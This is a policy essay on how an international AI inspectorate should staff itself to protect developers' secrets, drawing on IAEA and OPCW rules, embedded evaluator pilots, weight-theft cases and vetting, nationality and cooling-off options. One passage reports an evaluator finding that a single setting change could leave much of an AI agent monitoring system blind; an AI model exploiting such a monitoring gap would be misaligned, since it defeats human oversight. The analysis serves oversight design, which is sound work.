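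Forced departure can save money. The IAEA compared employing two people for seven years each with employing one person for 14, and found that employing two added €74,000 in costs but saved €150,000, a net gain of €76,000. That is only about €5,400 a year, or roughly three weeks' pay for a new inspector at the rates in a 2024 IAEA vacancy notice. The comparison, as Zhang and Inomata report it, does not include the value of lost knowledge. An experienced inspector who saved the agency a month of work a year would cancel out the gain.

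Poor handovers make the loss of expertise worse. Some important employees left the IAEA without passing on information their colleagues needed, which seriously disrupted work and sometimes hurt the agency's reputation with its partners. Yet Zhang and Inomata did not recommend ending the policy. Most government representatives and managers they met wanted to keep it, while most staff who answered their survey opposed it or wanted reform. Only 37% of staff replied, and those facing forced departure had a strong reason to do so.

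The policy's supporters also have a good argument about skill. New staff bring recent experience from laboratories and nuclear plants, and an inspector who left industry 20 years ago may not know the latest equipment. The OPCW also needs people with recent experience, because chemical production changes. But an inspectorate can recruit some newcomers every year without making everyone leave after seven years, and it can send its older inspectors on courses or short placements.

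Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department until 2005, warned an IAEA symposium of "an incipient crisis in staffing", especially in technical fields where private companies wanted the same people. His speech, *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (2010), proposed letting new staff choose between the existing system and a contract like those in the private sector. After a year's probation, the second contract would have no end date. The agency could end it at any time, but would have to give notice and pay compensation that reflected length of service.

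Goldschmidt argued that the IAEA could then keep good specialists and dismiss poor ones. The proposal would also reduce the number of people leaving with secrets and let the agency remove someone it no longer trusted before their contract expired.

But a Director General who can dismiss inspectors at any time can also dismiss one whose findings have angered a powerful government. A fixed seven-year contract protects that inspector better until it ends. An open-ended contract would suit an inspectorate only if managers had to give written reasons for a dismissal and an independent panel could overturn it. These safeguards would make it harder to remove poor performers, but that seems worth accepting to protect honest reports.

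### Moving inspectors instead of losing them

An organisation can also change what people work on without making them leave. The IAEA tells new inspectors that they will move between divisions during their service. It says the moves are meant to broaden their experience, promote a shared culture and maintain impartiality. The department has three operations divisions and a separate office for Iran, and inspectors may work in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo.

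Rotating inspectors between regions is a good way to keep them from becoming too attached to the places and people they inspect. IAEA inspectors travel for about 100 days a year, and some take long-term responsibility for a particular site or country. When inspectors move to another region, they stop seeing the same plant managers, and their successors can check the old assumptions. The agency keeps experienced employees, who must still follow its staff rules and can be dismissed for breaking them.

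Rotation also creates a reserve of people who know each country. When Iran removed experienced inspectors in 2023, anyone who had worked there earlier could have advised the replacements from Vienna, even if Iran refused to readmit them.

The disadvantage of rotation is that each inspector learns a wider range of secrets. Suppose 30 inspectors cover three regions, with ten in each. If they never move, ten people know the secrets of any one region. If they change regions every five years, all 30 will have spent five years in each region after fifteen years. A spy who stayed throughout could reveal the secrets of plants on several continents. Rotation can therefore replace making inspectors leave if the main worry is that they will become too close to the people they inspect, but not if the worry is how much one person knows.

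The OPCW would gain less than the IAEA from rotating its inspectors, since they seldom return to most plants. It could rotate its analysts in The Hague, who may follow the same countries for years. After four years, an analyst could move to a different group of countries and lose access to the old files the same day. The states in the new group would receive the usual 30 days' notice. For a month or two, the analyst could answer a successor's questions without opening the old files, which would be a better handover than a single interview before leaving.

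## What secrets would an AI inspectorate hold, and what staff rules do AI bodies have now?

As of early December 2026, no international body inspects AI companies. Many governments want more outside checks, and some have suggested a new institution to do them. Its staff, the AI secretariat, would learn some secrets that resemble a chemical plant's and others unlike any that OPCW inspectors handle. The public bodies that already test AI models rely mostly on ordinary civil service rules, which were not written for these secrets.

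### Calls for outside checks

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from about 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model became too capable (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an institution without those two countries would have few companies to inspect.

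Britain, France and Japan were among nine governments that signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with nine companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support testing by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. That wording leaves developers plenty of room to refuse. The French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

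Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

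The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules suit the panel's job, which is to give every country the same evidence to work from. The panel has no right to enter a company, so it has little need for rules about trade secrets.

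On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check whether AI developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. If many accepted, British civil servants would do part of an international inspectorate's work without being international civil servants.

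The American approach is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan their own standards body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Their model is FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it supervises.

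### What could an inspector remember?

Some AI secrets are as easy to memorise as the temperature of a chemical reactor, but others are far too large to memorise. Nobody has measured how long AI secrets keep their value, so the periods below are rough estimates.

| Secret | Can a person carry it in memory? | How long it stays valuable | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, the thief must copy the files | Perhaps one or two years commercially; longer if the model can help someone do serious harm | Rival developers, intelligence services, criminals |
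| Training methods | Often | Months to a few years | Rival developers |
| Data sources | Suppliers' names, yes; the data, no | Several years | Rival developers, copyright owners |
| Computing records | Totals and locations, yes; detailed logs, no | Months for plans, years for the layout of a site | Rivals, investors, foreign armed forces |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | The conclusion and sometimes the method | Until the developer fixes the problem; indefinitely for some biological knowledge | Criminals, terrorists, governments, investors |
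| Unpatched weaknesses | Often | Until users have installed a fix | Criminals, intelligence services |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, but reciting the numbers at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. An inspector who was able to connect a drive could therefore leak all the weights, while one who only looked at a screen could not.

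The theft of a model's weights would be hard to undo. The companies that signed the Paris declaration promised mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", but a stolen copy would be outside their control. They also acknowledged the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, which a thief with the weights could do without the developer noticing.

Training methods are closer to a chemical process. A developer may spend months finding the best order for a model's training data, or a way to reward the model for solving hard problems without teaching it to cheat. The answer might fit into a few sentences. A list of failed experiments might be just as short, and it would save a rival the cost of repeating them.

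These methods probably become outdated much faster than chemical ones. A plant may run the same process for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models several times a year. Employees also take what they know to competitors, because California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before a five-year secrecy agreement like the OPCW's expired. But an inspector who joined a rival company a month after leaving would bring knowledge that was still current, so the first year or so after departure matters most.

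The sources of training data can stay sensitive for longer, since an author may want to know years later whether a developer trained a model on their books. Computing records, such as those showing how many chips a company uses and for what, would be central to any agreement limiting large training runs. They would also interest investors, because news that a listed company had abandoned a large training run could move its share price.

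An AI secretariat would not have to hold all of this. It could test a model by sending it questions through an interface while the weights stayed on the developer's computers, much as OPCW inspectors consult process diagrams that never leave the plant. To check that two copies of a model were identical, inspectors could compare short digital fingerprints calculated from the weights. The secrets they took away would then be mainly methods and test results, which copying controls do little to protect.

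### When the finding itself is dangerous

Chemical secrets mostly matter to their owner and its competitors, but test results on AI models can endanger people with no connection to the developer, as two cryptography discoveries in 2026 showed.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

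The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a normal software update can't repair them, and people have to move to newer encryption standards that use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but organisations with fewer engineers may take much longer. If the weaknesses let someone decrypt messages, the findings could stay valuable even after everyone had moved, because an intelligence service may have stored old messages in the hope of reading them later.

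A good mathematician could probably remember the central idea of such an attack. Even someone who knew only which kind of cryptography was weak would know where to look, and the date of discovery might reveal which model could find the weakness. That may be why the companies withheld the dates as well as the methods.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication could help researchers without exposing anybody. The sensitivity of such a result therefore depends on how many people rely on the broken method, and it can fall as they stop relying on it.

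An international secretariat would also have to decide whom to warn. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted one government closely about what to disclose and when. If a secretariat's inspectors made the same discovery, telling all its members at once would give the attack to all their intelligence services, while telling only some would look like favouritism. Inspectors from the countries left out would know that their own governments were exposed and would have a strong patriotic reason to warn them, which would make staying silent a harder choice than OPCW inspectors usually face when they keep quiet about a foreign pesticide plant.

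Avoiding such discoveries would not solve the problem. The two companies argue that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, and that testing for them early gives defenders time to act. The US government's warning to adopt the new standards is an example of defenders using that time.

### Employees who took AI secrets

The best-documented recent theft involved files about Google's chips and data centres, but no model weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. He had copied the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He had also been building his own AI company in China.

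On 20 August a federal judge upheld Ding's theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing against the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

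Google had a record of the uploads and the help of American prosecutors, but the case still took almost three years from the indictment in early 2024 to reach this point, with an appeal to come. An AI secretariat would have no prosecutors of its own and no power to impose sanctions. It would have to waive the employee's immunity and persuade a state to bring the case, and the state whose companies had received the secrets would have little reason to do so.

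Civil lawsuits show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, and it later sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. If an allegation of copied files is not enough to implicate the new employer, a claim based on what an inspector remembers would be even weaker.

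Research on protecting weights concentrates on making them harder to copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. They recommended keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model and limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them.

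A speed limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are so large. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. But a page describing a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second.

An inspectorate would complicate this work because each inspector with direct access to weights would be another person the company must worry about but did not choose. Developers could reasonably offer inspectors the same two-person rule that applies to their own staff, pairing each inspector with an employee.

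### Staff rules at public AI bodies

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to an international inspectorate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary.

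Under Article 78 of the AI Act, everyone involved in applying the law must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion helps protect secrets, but it also means that an inspector who returns three years later can't compare the new records with the old ones.

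A scientific panel of experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Under Article 68, the experts must be independent of every AI developer, take no instructions and publicly declare their interests. The Commission may appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an outside professor could see much the same secrets as a permanent official.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models mainly by agreement with the developers. Both are parts of national governments, and their staff follow the general rules for public employees.

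| | Background checks | Nationality | Conflicts of interest | Jobs after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | National security clearance for posts that handle classified information | Normally EU citizens | Staff must report personal interests that could affect their work, and need permission for outside jobs | For two years staff must report new jobs; the Commission may forbid one that conflicts with its interests and relates to their last three years' work |
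| EU scientific panel | Article 68 sets none | Fair geographical representation | Independence from developers; public declaration of interests | Article 68 sets no limit |
| UK AI Security Institute | Criminal record and identity checks; higher clearance for some posts | Open to applicants of any nationality, according to 2025 job advertisements | Civil servants must declare relevant interests | Some staff need permission, including those who saw sensitive information about a new employer's competitors |
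| CAISI | Federal background investigation | Normally US citizens | It is a crime for staff to work on a matter that affects their own finances, with exemptions for small holdings | Former staff may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled |

The American rule on later jobs mainly protects the government from improper influence. A CAISI scientist who had tested one company's model could not argue that company's case to the government in the same matter, but could join a rival and help train its next model. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, but it would be difficult to prove that a former employee had broken this law by suggesting a better experiment in a meeting.

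The EU and British rules are better suited to the risk because they let officials consider what a person knows about a new employer's competitors, but they still depend on someone recognising the conflict. A rule about competitors could cover almost the whole AI industry, because a training method may be useful to every developer, whereas a method for making one pesticide matters to only a few manufacturers.

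These restrictions would affect moves like that of Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves are legal and do not suggest that anyone disclosed a secret. They are also likely to be common, because developers want to hire the people who can test frontier models.

Public AI bodies often pay much less than leading developers, so they would struggle to compensate staff for a long ban on returning to the industry. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000. The higher salaries included special allowances on top of normal civil service pay. US federal rules generally keep CAISI salaries below $200,000. Leading developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Public bodies can still attract people who want to work on safety despite the lower pay.

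None of these bodies offers a complete model for an AI secretariat. The Commission's staff, like international civil servants, may not take instructions from governments. Yet an American developer might wonder whether a French official would favour Mistral, France's leading AI company. The Commission also borrows experts whose national governments still pay them, an arrangement that caused much suspicion in Iraq. British and American staff answer to their own governments, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to let them in.

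### Evaluators with desks and badges

Private evaluators may soon see more than any of these officials. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to invite an outside team into the company's offices and give it desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, expressed support within hours.

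An OPCW team may spend up to 96 hours at a plant making Schedule 2 chemicals, with escorts throughout. An evaluator with a desk at an AI company might stay for months, eat lunch with the researchers and overhear conversations that have nothing to do with safety. This would make it much harder for the company to hide a problem, but it would also give the evaluator far more to remember and more time to become friendly with the people under evaluation.

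More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out conditions for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say an evaluation organisation should not belong to an AI developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. It should have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unwelcome report. Companies should admit several organisations and let them disagree publicly. The OPCW left Ian Henderson's study out of its Douma report, and under these conditions an inspector in his position would have had a recognised way to publish his view.

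The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They also want companies to limit non-disclosure agreements. Companies could ask for redactions before publication to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety, but only for a limited time.

These conditions protect the findings from the company much better than they protect the company's secrets from the evaluators. The letter does not require background checks, set rules on nationality or restrict later jobs. The ban on other business applies to the organisation, so an individual evaluator could own shares in a competitor unless the organisation's conflict-of-interest policy prevented it. Redaction controls what evaluators publish but not what they tell a new employer.

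This emphasis is reasonable, because the signatories were worried that companies would use confidentiality to hide bad news. The letter also describes its list as incomplete, and strict vetting could give a company or a government an excuse to exclude its critics. But the omission matters more as access grows, because a senior employee's access includes many of the secrets that are easiest to remember.

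The voluntary American plan leaves the same questions open. The deadlines in the White House statement cover when a company must hire an auditor, but not what qualifications the people doing the audit need. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to risk losing the contract. If the planned industry standards body borrowed engineers from its member companies, one developer's employee could read another developer's secrets.

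The governments' proposals are vaguer still. The September call refers to "qualified evaluators", the Paris declaration to independent ones, and the Manchester Compact to "independent experts". None of these texts explains who would check an evaluator's background, whether China could refuse an American or how soon an evaluator could join a rival developer. The Paris signatories do promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, "including employees and other relevant stakeholders". That wording might cover an inspector who thinks a superior has suppressed a finding.

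Technical research on verification could reduce the number of inspectors who need to see secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of checks. Some would use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, while others would depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A device could confirm how much computing a training run had used without showing an inspector the training method. A few technicians would still have to install and maintain the devices and investigate when two readings disagreed, and they would need the most careful staff rules.

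## Which staffing rules would suit a secretariat that holds AI firms' secrets?

An AI secretariat could start from the OPCW's staff rules, but many of its secrets would lose their value faster than the OPCW's do, and most of its qualified applicants would come from the companies it inspected. The published advice mainly concerns private evaluators, and some developers already let these evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has given company equipment and workspace to six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another evaluator is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

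*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses vetting, conflicts of interest, rotation and waiting periods before later jobs, all in the context of a voluntary agreement between a developer and an evaluator. Applying its advice to an international body takes some inference, especially on nationality and length of service.

### How long should the promise of secrecy last?

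METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evaluators can learn but not publish. METR could share its main conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might have helped other developers, but the evaluators still remember it.

A secretariat could copy the OPCW's secrecy agreement, which ends five years after an employee leaves. Everyone would know when the duty ended, and most training methods would be out of date by then. But a way to make a model help someone produce a pathogen might still be dangerous after five years, so that term would be long enough only for staff who saw nothing but commercial information.

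A confidentiality promise with no end date would close that gap, but it would also leave former evaluators unsure, many years later, whether they could mention an old technique in a lecture. Such a promise suits people who see results on dangerous capabilities, as long as it does not cover information that has lawfully become public.

The promise could instead last as long as each secret had value, which would match the harm most closely, but somebody would have to decide when that value had gone. Developers would have good reason to insist that everything was still valuable, and former evaluators could not easily seek advice, because describing a secret can give it away. METR had this difficulty in describing some of Anthropic's redactions.

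The best arrangement is probably a confidentiality agreement with no end date but with fixed release dates for less dangerous material. Evaluators might be free to disclose commercial information three years after they last had access to it, unless the developer persuaded an independent reviewer to extend the period. Results that could help someone cause serious harm would have no release date. Former staff would then only have to check the release date to know whether they could disclose something.

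Charnock and colleagues also want agreements with evaluators to preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have. An international agreement should go further and let serving and former staff take their concerns to an outside reviewer. Such a reviewer would be useful at the OPCW too.

### Who should vet the applicants?

Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting as one way to keep secrets from competitors, although they accept that it adds costs and can slow an assessment. An international body would also have to decide who does the vetting.

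*National clearance* would be the most thorough check, but, as at the OPCW, rival states would distrust each other's clearances, and governments could withdraw them from inspectors they disliked. It is best for a small group of allies that already share secrets.

Politics can easily affect staffing decisions. In April 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, while he was preparing to take over CAISI, the American AI testing centre. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

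The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict (cited in 张, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. If the report is right, the centre lost a director with inside knowledge of two leading developers because the government was in conflict with one company.

*A mixed panel* would stop any one government from deciding alone whom to approve. It might have five members from different regions, none of them employed by a developer. They would check each applicant's police certificates, past jobs, debts and business interests, then hold an interview. The panel would have no investigators of its own, and members from rival states might block each other's candidates. Majority votes and written reasons would reduce the risk of blocking. A panel suits a secretariat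 whose member states distrust each other, at least for posts with wide access.

The panel could also ask about friendships. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

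A panel could ask applicants to name any partner, close relative or housemate who works for an AI developer, and the secretariat could then avoid assigning them to that company. Excluding everyone with friends in the industry would leave too few evaluators.

*Modest checks with tight access* would cost least. The secretariat would confirm each applicant's identity, employment and criminal record, then let them see only what their task required. This approach would work well for someone who counts chips in a data centre, but less well for an evaluator who spends months learning how a developer trains its models.

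### Should Americans inspect American companies?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so nationality rules that work at the OPCW could leave an AI secretariat with too few experts.

The secretariat could make the best use of its American and Chinese staff by assigning them anywhere, subject to each state's right to refuse named people. But the Chinese government might not believe an American's favourable report on an American company, and it could refuse every American who applied to inspect a Chinese one. Free assignment would suit a secretariat only if its main members had already agreed to limit such refusals.

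If inspectors could not inspect companies in their own country, they would not be tempted to protect a national champion. But the rule would also send American inspectors into Chinese companies and Chinese inspectors into American ones, which both governments would probably like even less. If they also could not inspect companies in rival countries, the secretariat's American and Chinese experts would have almost no frontier developers left to inspect.

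A third option is to have inspectors work in pairs. An American evaluator could work at Google alongside a Kenyan, and both would sign the report. The secretariat would get the American's experience, and other governments would have a witness from a country with no frontier developer. But two people would learn the secrets instead of one, and the less experienced partner may not notice what the other leaves out. Pairing is best when the necessary skill is rare. For checking chips and power meters, it is better to bar inspectors from inspecting companies in their home country, because many countries have engineers who can do that work.

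Nationality rules do little to protect a firm's secrets from competitors in its own country. Google's methods may be worth as much to OpenAI as to a company in Beijing, and an American evaluator could take them to OpenAI.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make inspectors' nationality much less important. The inspecting body would give the United States and China all the information it received or produced, including inspection results, so that both could check compliance independently. Neither government would need to recruit an inspector to learn what was in the files. But a developer's secrets would reach two governments, however discreet the inspectors were.

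### Shares, former employers and later jobs

People who can test frontier models usually learned how at a developer, or could get a job at one. They would earn much less at a secretariat. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Federal filings show that its research scientists also receive base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 (Shibu, 2026, *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*).

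Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the highest pay for AI researchers at over $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher at a university. One possible reason is that top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. An evaluator with similar access would learn some of the same results.

Suppose the secretariat paid $200,000 a year. A scientist on the lowest of those OpenAI salaries, with an average stock award, would receive $1.745 million, almost nine times as much. Many employees receive less stock than the average, but the gap would still be large.

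*Recusal*, which means keeping people off work where they have a conflict of interest, lets a secretariat hire from industry immediately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that recent employees of developers could do narrow technical tasks within a larger audit instead of leading it. Recusal is weaker in an industry with so few companies, because a former Google engineer who is kept off inspections of Google would still examine its competitors, and a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit Google. It is best for a personal tie to one company, such as a spouse who works there.

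Letting staff hold both jobs under safeguards may also fail politically. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research funding agency ARIA, joined Anthropic and planned to keep both jobs, under safeguards approved by a government department. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that five days after joining Anthropic, he announced he would give up the ARIA post. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. The member states behind an international secretariat would probably be even harder to satisfy than British MPs.

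Selling shares removes a financial interest that recusal leaves in place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar ban for lead auditors. Read literally, both rules would let someone evaluate Anthropic while owning shares in OpenAI.

An AI secretariat should therefore require its inspectors and evaluators to sell their direct holdings in every frontier developer and in the companies that supply most of their chips. Some applicants would refuse, and those with shares in private companies might be unable to sell. Both groups could still advise on test design without seeing any developer's secrets. Staff with no access to confidential material would only need to declare their shares.

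*A paid cooling-off period* would restrict the jobs staff can take just after they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might have to wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. Since many AI secrets lose much of their value within a year, a year's wait could protect them better than it would protect a chemical process. The wait would also reduce the temptation to write a kind report about a future employer.

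The waiting period would put off some of the best applicants, and a secretariat could not fully compensate staff for it. If 15 people left each year, matching the $1.745 million for each of them would cost about $26 million, more than the $21 million needed to pay 105 staff $200,000 each. Continuing to pay the 15 leavers their old salaries for a year would cost $3 million. They could live comfortably on that, but it would not make up for what a developer would have paid.

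A full year is justified for people who have recently seen training methods. Six months may be enough for those who have seen only the location and size of data centres. Member states should fund these periods through the secretariat's budget, so that no evaluator depends on payments from a developer.

### Should they stay for three years, seven or fifteen?

The table applies the earlier turnover calculation, with the same assumptions, to a secretariat of 105 people.

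| | Three-year limit | Seven-year limit | Fifteen-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving each year | 35 | 15 | 7 |
| Former staff who left within the past five years | 175 | 75 | 35 |
| Average service of current staff | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Share of staff in their first year | 33% | 14% | 7% |
| Share of valuable secrets held by former staff, if secrets last one year | 17% | 7% | 3% |
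| Share of valuable secrets held by former staff, if secrets last five years | 70% | 36% | 17% |
| Yearly cost of paying every leaver $200,000 for a year | $7 million | $3 million | $1.4 million |

The effect of a three-year limit depends heavily on how long secrets stay valuable. If they stay valuable for five years, the limit leaves 70% of them with former staff, whom the secretariat can no longer dismiss. If they stay valuable for only one year, the share falls to 17%, and a one-year cooling-off period would keep those people out of competing companies until the secrets had expired.

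AI skills also go out of date quickly, which is the best argument for a short limit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask developers' researchers whether their methods for keeping models under control will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. Someone who left a developer five years ago might not know which problems to look for.

Evaluators can keep their skills current while they work at the secretariat. They would handle new models every few months, and the secretariat could pay for them to spend time at universities or on their own research. Making people leave is a worse way to keep skills current, because a third of the staff would always be in their first year.

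Some knowledge also becomes more useful with time. During a three-week pilot at Anthropic, a METR evaluator found that changing one setting could make the company's monitoring system misidentify the activity of its AI agents, so that much of it might go unmonitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A skilled person can find such a flaw quickly, but someone who knew several developers' systems well would probably find more.

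Nobody has measured how fast AI skills go out of date, so the best limit on length of service is uncertain. If skills stay current for two years and secrets stay sensitive for five, the secretariat should keep people longer and retrain them. If both last about a year, it can accept more turnover, provided it pays for a cooling-off period. Findings about biological weapons or widely used cryptography may stay dangerous for much longer, so few people should see them, and turnover among those people should be low.

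One term limit for all staff would therefore be a poor compromise. Three years could suit specialists who come from industry for a particular project. Seven years makes more sense for site inspectors, since they need experience but might become too friendly with the managers they meet. Someone who runs the archive could stay for fifteen years, because record-keeping skills last longer and each new custodian is another person with access to every file.

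Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews so that nobody grows too close to one developer. Rotation would suit a secretariat less well if its main worry were trade secrets, because each move would show the evaluator another company's methods. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, they suggest that colleagues who don't work inside the company review the findings from time to time.

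### Keeping the secrets at the company

A secretariat could also arrange its work so that it has to trust fewer people so heavily. The simplest way is to examine the material at the developer's premises, on a computer that cannot send anything outside. American patent cases offer a precedent. Charnock and colleagues describe how experts in these cases read the other side's source code on a secured computer, take no copies and have every inspection logged.

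Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that some security incidents took place in outside testers' computing environments, and that the company has therefore asked outsiders who test its unreleased models with weakened cyber protections to follow agreed security practices. Testing at the developer's offices reduces the number of places that need to be secured.

Evaluators who work at a developer's site will pick up some unrelated secrets, and if the developer controls the computer they use, it can see which files they open and guess what they suspect. The secretariat could put its own computer in a locked room at the site, let the developer inspect the computer before use and after each visit, and keep the evaluators' notes in a sealed safe in the same room. This arrangement is best for a long assessment of methods or weights, when the secrets are worth more than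 the room costs.

Access can also be narrower than promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. An international agreement would need to specify what inspectors can see and who settles the dispute when a developer refuses access.

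A two-person rule would require two authorised people to open the safe, connect a drive or approve a file for removal. This makes copying much harder for one dishonest employee, but both people can still remember what they read, and the rule may mean that an extra person reads it. It therefore suits model weights and archives better than a short description of a training method, which one evaluator might be able to read alone.

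Inspectors can sometimes ask questions instead of reading files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviewing developers' employees in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting the interviews to a narrow scope agreed in advance, to protect sensitive information. An inspector might ask whether a certain training run took place without learning how it worked. But an employee who knew about a different violation might never be asked about it.

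### Could an AI system read the files instead?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists AI-assisted verification. A secretariat could use an AI system to read confidential material and report only findings that both sides had agreed it could disclose.

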